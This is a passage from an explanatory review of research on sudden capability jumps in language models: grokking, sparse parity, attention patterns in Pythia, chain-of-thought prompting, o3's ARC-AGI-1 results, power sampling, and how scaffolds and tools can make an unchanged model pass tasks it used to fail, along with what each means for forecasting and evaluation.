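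The team then tried something closer to a real language model. Pre-training many large models was too expensive, so they took two open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They continued training each whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this with up to 80 different reinitialisations per mixture.

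When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into one group near 0% and another at 25% (the score for guessing) or above. With more than 20% MMLU, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The larger model already did so consistently at 10%. The split at 10% also appeared in the models' loss on the MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). Their losses on the training text formed a single smooth peak, so they did not reveal the split.

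The MMLU experiment is limited evidence about ordinary pre-training because the models were relearning a skill after losing part of their weights, and the groups differed mostly in whether they could produce an answer in the required format. It does show that models trained on natural text can still split into groups when measured with a continuous metric.

Chance can also decide which of two rules a model learns. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the rules disagree. Extra capacity made six-layer models more systematic. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

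### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change that makes a skill appear. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each model has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of its 143,000-step training run, so the team could find roughly when it learned a skill.

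In one task, the prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and the model has to supply the missing number. All ten models at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and the timing varied between seeds at the same model size.

The probability a model assigned to the correct number stayed very small until shortly before the model learned the task, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. A companion post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), reports that this probability rose from near zero to about 0.6 in one 410-million-parameter model. The probability is for a single token, so the jump can't come from multiplying success rates over a long answer.

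A change in the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, explains the jump. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of one over that token and the earlier ones, and mostly passes on information from the tokens with the largest weights. Before the jump, the heads that mattered for copying spread their weight fairly evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and another on the number to be copied.

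To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and just after it. They replaced a head's attention weights in the earlier checkpoint with those the same head computed in the later one, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads together closed most of the gap in probability. They found similar results when models had to repeat a word from earlier in the prompt, continue a numbered list, or choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence.

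The experiment is strong evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns but could already do most of the computation that follows them, though some of the effect's size comes from choosing the heads that had the largest effect. The experiment could not have given advance warning of the jump, because the attention patterns came from a model that already had the skill.

The jumps may also look sharper than they would on a whole benchmark. Baherwani and colleagues mostly analysed one prompt per task, but found that a model learned different examples of the same task at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually. They also tracked the probability itself rather than its logarithm. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.01 is barely visible on a linear scale, but it would be a thousandfold improvement and might be a useful warning.

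The companion post also reports that Pythia models of the same size but with different seeds reached similar training loss, though their skills differed. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss score almost the same. The two results may be compatible, since Du and colleagues averaged over whole benchmarks and saw thresholds only in models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues tested no models above 410 million parameters, and say it is an open question whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills.

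### Why partial progress on sparse parity earns nothing

The sparse parity task is a small example of how learning can go on for a long time with no visible result. The input is a row of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from examples alone which k bits matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. In one of their cases, n = 50 and k = 3, so there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits.

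Suppose the correct output is x₁x₂x₃ and a network has settled on x₁x₂x₄, so that two of its three bits are right. Multiplying the two products together gives x₃x₄, because x₁² and x₂² both equal 1. Since x₃x₄ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, the network agrees with the correct output exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss. The same is true of every wrong set. If S is the correct set of bits and S′ is the network's guess,

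$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{i \in S'} x_i\right] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S' = S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A score based on the answers gives no credit for being two-thirds of the way there, so accuracy stays around 50% for most of training and then rises quickly. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that almost all the time before success passes with an error rate of at least 49%. (Reinforcement learning has similar plateaus on tasks where every attempt fails and so earns the same reward.)

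Baherwani and colleagues adapted the task for transformers. Their model receives 16 bits and must output 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. The training loss fell in sharp steps separated by long plateaus, and each drop came from the model learning one more output bit. At the drop they examined most closely, two attention heads switched from spreading their weight fairly evenly to concentrating it on the three relevant bits.

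When the team biased the heads towards the right bits from the start, the plateaus disappeared. The effect was largest when each output depended on eight input bits instead of three. The model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias, but finished learning in under 1,000 with it. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. The task was hardest around eight bits and easy again at 16, where there is only one possible set. This suggests that most of the difficulty is in finding the relevant bits, and that the calculation is easy once the model has them.

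Longer inputs had a similar effect. In a second task, each cell in a row changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule is equally simple for any row length, but the plateau was longer for longer rows. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps unless the team biased its attention. If real skills are learned the same way, skills that require finding a few relevant details in a long text are good candidates for sudden jumps.

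### Progress that the loss does not show

Networks learning sparse parity plateau for a long time and then suddenly succeed, but Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that they are not guessing at random until they get lucky. None of a million training runs succeeded unusually early, as some would have if the networks were guessing. Training time also depended much more on a network's initial weights than on which examples it saw.

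Barak and colleagues' explanation is that training slightly favours the relevant bits from the beginning. Each weight changes according to how the correct output, multiplied by that weight's bit, correlates with whether the neuron is active. Multiplying the output by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1. For a simple starting network with an even k, they showed that the shorter product correlates more strongly with the neuron's activity, by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2). That is about 0.003 for four relevant bits out of 51, ignoring constant factors. Training can amplify this small difference over many steps.

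To track this progress, they measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily while the loss stayed flat, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on noise. An observer can compute this number without knowing which bits are relevant, but it only shows that training has moved some weight a long way. A language model learns thousands of things at once, so some weights are always moving, and the number would not identify which skill was about to appear.

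Grokking is the best-known example of hidden progress. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained on small datasets generated by simple rules. Some networks memorised the training examples while still doing no better than chance on new ones, then much later reached perfect scores on those too.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was doing. The network, a one-layer transformer, learned addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round to 0 at 113, as hours do at 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It memorised the training pairs quickly but began to get the others right only after roughly 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

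The finished network treats each number as an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles and the wrap-around takes care of itself. For inputs a and b, its score for a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of waves,

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where k takes five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and the α_k are positive weights. Every wave peaks when c equals a + b modulo 113. At other values of c the waves largely cancel, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

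Nanda and colleagues used these five frequencies to build two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five waves in its output, so it falls as the network gets better at the wave method. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove those waves, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the waves instead of memorized answers.

The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 epochs. From then until about epoch 9,400, its ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and test pairs, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. The network was steadily building the wave method during these roughly 8,000 epochs. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised solution.

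These measures came too late to serve as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues got the five frequencies from the finished network. An observer at epoch 5,000 would have had to suspect that the network was using waves, then identify the right frequencies in a partly formed mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

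Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of the squared weights, which can be computed without knowing the solution. It fell smoothly while the wave method was forming, so a simple measure did change early, but an observer would not have known what the fall meant. Even with all their measures, they could not predict when the transition would come.

### Looking for an early signal in language models

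Grokking experiments train on a small dataset thousands of times, whereas language models usually train on most of their text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar effect in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

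Li and colleagues took ten checkpoints from the training run and grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them settled at a low value. They also grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, and matched these groups with groups of similar texts. In the groups they show, benchmark accuracy rose sharply long after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The delay is interesting, but the sharpness is weak evidence of abrupt learning, because grouping questions by when the model learned them guarantees a steep rise at about that point.

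Their measures of internal change are more promising. One compares the routes that different texts take through the experts, and the other measures how consistent a text's route is from one layer to the next. Both need only training text, not benchmark questions or knowledge of how the model solves them. Both had absolute correlations above 0.92 with accuracy in mathematics, programming, commonsense and science, while training and validation loss were much less reliable.

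These correlations do not show whether the routes can give early warning, however. Li and colleagues calculated them only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, which left fewer than ten points per subject. Two quantities that both move steadily over a few checkpoints will often correlate strongly. A useful test would check whether the routes change before accuracy does, and whether they stay the same in runs where accuracy never rises. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which oscillations in the loss early in training predicted whether small networks would later grok.

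*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) tested more directly whether information about an answer is present before a model can give it. The study used a 30-million-parameter model and an invented world of entities and relations. Each question names a starting entity and a chain of relations to follow, and there are 40 possible answers. Training started with short chains and moved on to longer ones when the model answered more than 95% of new questions correctly.

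One version of the model, trained on English-like sentences, took 13,055 epochs to master chains of three relations. During that time it never correctly answered more than three of 40 test questions with four relations, and by the end it answered none correctly. Once the training data included four-relation questions, it passed 95% accuracy within eight epochs. Its earlier scores on those questions did not predict how quickly it would learn them.

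Lam-Muir then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the answer from the model's activations. He applied them to questions the model had not yet answered correctly. In the English-like version, the probes predicted the model's future answer 5.6% of the time. Random guessing would score 2.5%, and probes on an untrained model scored the same, but a baseline that used only how common each answer was reached 4.8%. The gain over that baseline was less than one extra correct answer per 100 questions (p = 0.013). In a second version of the model, trained on symbols instead of sentences, the probes reached 10.2%, against 4.6% for both the untrained model and the frequency baseline (p = 0.001).

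The symbolic result is reasonably convincing evidence that some information about the answer was present early. The English-like result is marginal. The effect was uneven in both versions, and the probes never identified about half of the 40 answers. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so these results don't show that the model had partly worked out the answer.

For forecasting, it matters more whether this information builds up before a skill appears, which Lam-Muir could not measure. The probes apply only to questions the model still gets wrong, and questions leave that group when the model learns them. Only 54.6% of the questions stayed in the group from one checkpoint to the next, so a rise or fall in probe accuracy could reflect a change in which questions remained. He had decided in advance to check for this problem, found no set of questions that would avoid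 it, and reported no curve of probe accuracy across checkpoints.

### Which jumps an internal measure could have caught

An internal measure can warn of a jump only if it changes before the outputs do and evaluators can choose it before they know how the model will solve the task. None of the measures in these studies has clearly met both conditions for a specific skill in a language model.

| Measure | What it tracks | Did it change before the outputs? | Can evaluators choose it without the solution? |
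|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | Reliance on the final wave method | Yes, by about 8,000 epochs | No |
| Sum of squared weights (Nanda and colleagues) | Overall size of the weights | Yes | Yes, but it does not identify a skill |
| Largest weight change (Barak and colleagues) | Movement away from the starting weights | Yes | Yes, but it does not identify a skill |
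| Focus of attention heads (Baherwani and colleagues) | How narrowly heads concentrate their weight | No, it changed at the same time | Yes |
| Routes through experts (Li and colleagues) | How similar and consistent the routes are | Not tested | Yes |
| Linear probes (Lam-Muir) | Whether activations carry the answer | Yes, but weakly | Yes, if the correct answers are known |

Grokking and sparse parity are the clear cases in which measurements inside the network reveal a coming jump before the outputs do. Both involve small networks that learn one known rule. Skills such as copying in Pythia may be similar, but the evidence so far shows only that attention patterns change at about the same time as the outputs. Closely spaced checkpoints might reveal an earlier sign, as might the log-probability of the correct token, which can be measured without access to the model's internals.

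In the addition and grammar experiments, chance determined whether a model learned the skill at all, while for copying in the larger Pythia models it affected only the timing. In sparse parity, the initial weights largely determined the timing, so someone who understood them well enough could in principle predict it from the start. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model. Even if a developer trained enough small models to estimate the odds of a skill appearing at the next scale, it still would not know whether the one large model it trains will have that skill.

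## Step-by-step reasoning and extra computation at answer time

A test that makes a model answer immediately can miss a skill the model has. In 2022, researchers found that some language models failed most of a reasoning test when they had to answer immediately, but passed much of it when they wrote out their working first, without any change to their weights.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved maths problems followed by a new one. The examples in the standard prompt contained only a question and an answer, while those in the chain-of-thought prompt also included a few sentences of working. Adding the working raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. GPT-3 had reached 55%, but only after fine-tuning on the task and with a second model to check its answers.

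In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without giving the model any examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the model's response back to it with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

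| Test | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Last Letter (join the last letters of four names) | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 12.7% | 54.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The StrategyQA gain is an artifact of the baseline prompt. The baseline score of 12.7% is far below chance for yes-or-no questions, and it rose to 54.3% when Kojima and colleagues asked for the immediate answer with the plain phrase "The answer is". The same change of prompt barely affected the GSM8K result (12.5% without reasoning and 40.5% with it). PaLM 540B, which had no instruction tuning, improved about as much on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%, so the effect does not depend on that kind of post-training.

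Last Letter is the closest of these to a capability jump, because the model almost never succeeded until it wrote out its steps. Adding one sentence to the prompt can't have taught it the skill, so the model must already have had the capability.

### What the likelihood of an immediate answer leaves out

Let x be a question, y its correct answer and z a text of reasoning. In this notation, the answer likelihood that evaluators usually measure is p(y | x). If the model reasons first, its chance of ending with the correct answer is

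$$P_{\text{reasoned}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

The sum has one term for every reasoning text the model might write. Each term is the probability that the model writes that text multiplied by the probability that it then gives the correct answer.

The two quantities differ, although the formula looks like the law of total probability, which would make them equal. Here p(y | x) is the probability that the answer comes immediately after x. The model computes this probability before writing any reasoning, and it need not match the conclusion the model would reach afterwards.

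Suppose a problem gives a starting digit and five operations to carry out on it in turn, and asks for the final digit (all figures invented). A model that can't do this in its head gives each digit a probability of 10%. If it writes out the steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all five right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Suppose also that a text with a mistake in it still ends on the right digit one time in ten. Then

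$$P_{\text{reasoned}} \approx 0.774 \times 1 + 0.226 \times 0.1 \approx 0.80.$$

The same model performs at chance when it answers immediately but is right 80% of the time when it reasons step by step first. Scoring the immediate answers with a continuous metric instead of accuracy doesn't reveal this ability, because their log-probability and Brier score are also exactly what guessing would give.

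There are too many possible z to add up, but an evaluator can estimate the sum by sampling many reasoning texts and counting how often the final answer is right. A related method, self-consistency, samples many texts and takes the most common final answer as an estimate of the one with the largest sum. It raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.9% to 74.4%.

### Why written steps add computation

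A transformer produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the layer below. It can do many computations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence, however long the problem is. Each token the model writes becomes an input to the bottom layer in the next pass, so a result that took the whole stack to compute can serve as the starting point for further work.

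Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made this precise by asking how a transformer's power depends on t(n), the number of tokens it writes before answering an input of length n. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}^{*}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The asterisk means that the upper bound ignores logarithmic factors.

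- A transformer that writes nothing can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. If standard conjectures hold, this class excludes finding out whether a path connects two points in a directed network.
- Writing a number of tokens proportional to log n adds little.
- Writing a number proportional to n lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine, a device that updates a single state as it reads each input.
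- Writing a number that grows as a polynomial in n lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles is a finite-state problem of this kind, because each arrangement depends on the one before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task, on repeated squaring and on evaluating logic circuits. Shallow models succeeded when they wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps models needed many layers or failed completely. Shallow models could solve modular addition, which a network can do in parallel, without written steps. The team also proved that T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

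These theorems depend on several assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length, while Li and colleagues fix the precision and let the size of the model's internal vectors grow instead. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume an idealised form of attention, a rule that hides the current token, and a modified normalisation step. The limits on what transformers can do without written steps rely on conjectures about which problems are inherently serial. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps still place them inside TC⁰.

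The positive theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The theorems about limits apply to problems that grow without bound. A GSM8K problem takes only a handful of steps and large models have dozens of layers, so no theorem rules out a large model answering one immediately. The models in the 2022 studies probably failed to do so because training had not taught them to carry out the steps internally, whereas their training text contained many worked solutions to imitate.

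An experiment by Wei and colleagues supports the idea that models need to pass results from one step to the next. They had models write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, then answer. This gave the models extra forward passes, but a dot carries no intermediate result, and scores were about the same as when the models answered directly. Asking for the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

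Developers can also add serial steps that produce no readable text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses models that do this by passing their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. An evaluator could still measure such a model's success rate, but couldn't read its intermediate steps to give partial credit.

### o3 and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

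The best-known jump from this kind of reasoning came in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A preview version of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers, then scored 75.7% on 100 non-public puzzles.

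| o3-preview setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower computation | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Higher computation | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates based on a later price for a related model, $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize's original estimates were lower. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison quotes $6,677 for a lower-computation run on 400 public puzzles, which works out at about $60 per million tokens. People solve the puzzles for about $5 per puzzle.

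Dividing the tokens by the number of puzzles and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings. The higher-compute setting therefore produced more attempts of about the same length. It used roughly 170 times as much computation and raised the score by 11.8 points.

An evaluator who had followed only OpenAI's GPT models would have had almost no warning, but other ARC-AGI-1 results were already much higher. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* reports that entries to the 2024 ARC Prize had reached about 55% on its test set, using language models with extra fine-tuning and computation on each puzzle. ARC Prize adds that a large ensemble of competition entries could score 81%, and that simple enumeration of possible programs had reached up to 50% years earlier. These scores showed that 5% was a poor guide to what language models could do with more work on each puzzle, but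 they didn't show that a general model was about to succeed, because they came from different hidden puzzle sets and from systems built for the benchmark.

It is harder to say how much of o3-preview's score came from answer-time computation and how much from training. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Comparing it with the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 helps only a little, because the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products and run with less computation, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark, though its training data probably included some of the public puzzles.

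The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, even though seven of its 100 medium-effort answers were never returned and so counted as wrong. It could therefore do well without direct training on the puzzles. According to ARC Prize, systems that write a single chain of thought usually score no higher than about 30%.

The comparisons within a single model isolate answer-time computation and show gains of about 12 points each. But even the lower-compute settings included a lot of reasoning, so these gains don't measure its full effect. Measuring that would require running o3 without reasoning, and the published results include no such run. The 70-point difference between GPT-4o and o3-preview therefore combines the effects of new training (including any contribution from reinforcement learning), longer reasoning, and repeated sampling.

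### Drawing better reasoning from a model by sampling alone

Researchers can rule out training as a cause by changing only how they sample from a fixed model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested whether this could match the gains from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Its method, power sampling, favours whole texts to which the model already assigns high probability. If the model gives a text probability p, power sampling is designed to produce it with probability proportional to p^α, with α = 4 in the main experiments.

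Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's output less random, because a lower temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a text can begin with word A, which has one possible continuation, or word B, which has three. The full text beginning with A has probability 0.4, and each of the three beginning with B has probability 0.2. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is more likely. Low-temperature sampling uses only the probabilities of the first words, which gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B is more likely. Power sampling can therefore avoid a likely opening that leads only to unlikely solutions.

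Computing these weights for every possible text is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their procedure generates part of a solution, chooses a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model, and repeats. The procedure never checks whether an answer is correct. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

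| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO training on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on MATH500 and GPQA and beat it on HumanEval. But lowering the temperature, which any evaluator can do, accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. An evaluator who used ordinary sampling would have badly underestimated this model simply by not lowering the temperature.

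The results are good evidence of latent ability, but they don't show a jump from zero, since the model already solved half the MATH500 problems. Its pass@k under ordinary sampling also caught up with power sampling at large k. Ordinary sampling could therefore already produce the extra correct answers given enough samples, and power sampling made them more frequent.

### Whether reasoned scores rise gradually

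A defender of smooth metrics can reply that the early evaluators measured the wrong thing, and would have seen a gradual rise if they had scored answers after reasoning. This is true for some problems, including the digit example if each operation becomes easier for better models while immediate answers stay at chance.

| Accuracy per written step | Immediate answer | After reasoning, 5 operations | After reasoning, 20 operations |
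|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 70% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 85% | 10% | 50% | 13% |
| 95% | 10% | 80% | 42% |

On problems with five operations, the score with step-by-step reasoning gives plenty of warning. On problems with 20 operations, it stays near chance until the model gets most steps right, for the same reason that exact-match scores on long answers do. To see the improvement earlier, an evaluator would also have to score the individual steps.

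The 2022 experiments look more like the second case. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered immediately. But the team tested only a few model sizes and took one answer per question, so they could have missed a slow rise from a very low success rate.

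"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports that 46% of 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA 137B were almost correct, with errors such as a miscalculation or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. The almost correct solutions give some support to the view that ability improves smoothly, because partial credit would have picked up that progress.

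Scores on answers given without step-by-step reasoning can even suggest the wrong trend with model size. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) studied tasks on which larger models had tended to do worse. With one solved example and no reasoning, PaLM 540B was still worse than a 1-billion-parameter model, or not much better, on most of them. With chain-of-thought prompts, scores on four of the tasks rose with model size, and scores on a fifth task were nearly perfect at every size.

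In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) looked for an early sign of larger models' reasoning performance in models too small to solve the problems. A 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fluctuated and drifted downwards as the model trained on more text, but the likelihood it gave to a solution written by a much stronger model improved smoothly. They refined this measure by giving more weight to tokens that the stronger model had been confident about. Across six benchmarks, the weighted measure tracked the scores of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models better than token edit distance or the probability of the correct answer did.

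This is the best evidence for the reply, but the method needs a stronger model that can already write the solutions. Koh and colleagues also used the larger models' known scores to fit the curve that links likelihood to accuracy. The curve carried over to a second training corpus, which helps a developer choose data, but it can't predict when a model will first solve a new kind of problem. The score also covers only one z in the sum. A small model might rarely write the expert's solution but often reach the answer another way, which may be one reason the method ranked different models so poorly in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*.

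Sampling the model's own reasoning requires no expert, but the result still depends on the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that longer worked examples generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500. On harder problems, examples can make the model's reasoning too short, so the developers left them out and used pass@k with many samples. They report that some base models solve difficult tasks this way even when correct samples are rare.

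Evaluators can now plot such scores against model size, reasoning length and number of samples, which would reveal many abilities that models don't show when they answer immediately. In 2020, they would first have had to think of asking models to reason step by step.

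## Tools and scaffolds around an unchanged model

A model that only writes text cannot test its code by running it or look up a fact it never learned, however long it reasons. A scaffold lets it do both. The simplest scaffold is a program that sends the model the task, runs each command the model writes, adds the output to the text and prompts the model for the next command. With a scaffold, a model may start to pass a task it always failed, even though its weights have not changed.

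Scaffolds help partly by giving the model new abilities and information. They let it edit files or open web pages, and they return the result of each action, such as an error message that identifies the faulty line. On long tasks, the scaffold also has to carry earlier findings forward as notes or summaries, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Scaffolds can also make better use of repeated attempts. Retries help only if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, so scaffolds usually combine them with checking, for example by running tests on code. Some scaffolds search, exploring several partial solutions and dropping the unpromising ones. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) review a search method called Tree of Thoughts in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. On a puzzle where the player must make 24 from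 four numbers, the model proposes next calculations and rates them, and a search algorithm picks which to continue. They estimate that this takes over 100 times as much computation as writing out one line of reasoning.

### A 20-step task

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the model completes the task about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). If a scaffold raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

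Checking and retrying can produce this improvement without making the model any better at its first attempt. Suppose the scaffold checks every step, catches a share d of the errors, and never rejects a correct step. After a caught error the model tries the step again, as often as necessary. The step then ends up correct with probability s, where

$$s = 0.8 + 0.2\,d\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{0.8}{1 - 0.2\,d}.$$

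The 0.8 is the probability that the first attempt is correct, and 0.2d is the probability that it is wrong and the error is caught, which returns the model to where it started.

| Share of errors caught | Success per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1% |
| 50% | 89% | 9% |
| 80% | 95% | 38% |
| 92% | 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 95% |

An evaluator who tests the model without the checker would get little warning from the usual scores. On a test of 50 such tasks, the model would have a better than even chance of failing all of them. Partial credit for the steps completed before the first error would average about 4 out of 20. But a model that always completes the first four steps and can never do the fifth would get about the same score, and retries would not help it.

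The evaluator can tell these two models apart by testing each step separately, starting from a correct version of the earlier work. One model scores 80% on every step, while the other scores zero on the fifth. Unlike scoring a model on an expert's written solution, this test gives the model realistic help, because the scaffold also corrects most earlier mistakes.

The evaluator also needs to know how often a second attempt succeeds after a failed one. An average of 80% could come from 16 steps the model always gets right and four it always gets wrong, in which case retrying gains nothing. The evaluator could have predicted the 67% before anyone built the scaffold by using this retry success rate, the success rate on each step and the share of errors a checker would catch. Pass@100 on the whole task would also have been a warning, because at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed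 about 69% of the time.

### Steps that are impossible without the tool

Some steps are impossible until the model gets a tool. For example, a model cannot take a reading from a laboratory instrument it has no access to. Suppose this reading is step 3 of the 20, and the model already succeeds at every other step 98% of the time. Without the tool, partial credit never exceeds 2 out of 20 and pass@k is zero for every k. If the tool raises the success rate on step 3 to 98% too, the success rate on the whole task goes from 0% to 67%.

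Davidson and colleagues describe a real system in which several copies of GPT-4 could search the web, read equipment manuals and write code to control a liquid-handling robot. Given only a request to synthesise ibuprofen, the system could look up a method and write the robot's instructions. GPT-4 alone could have described a synthesis but not carried one out.

An evaluator can sometimes test for such a jump before the tool exists by having a person stand in for the tool. The model writes a request, the person returns what the tool would have returned, and the model continues. This shows whether the model makes the right requests and can use the replies, but it only works for tools the evaluator has thought of.

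Access to a tool is not always enough. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translator, did much better at arithmetic and factual questions but not significantly better at translation. Smaller versions struggled to learn to use tools at all.

### Converting gains into training compute

Davidson and colleagues sorted improvements made after pre-training into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Some of these change the model's weights, so the review covers more than scaffolds. Because researchers had tested the methods on different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues compared them by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain.

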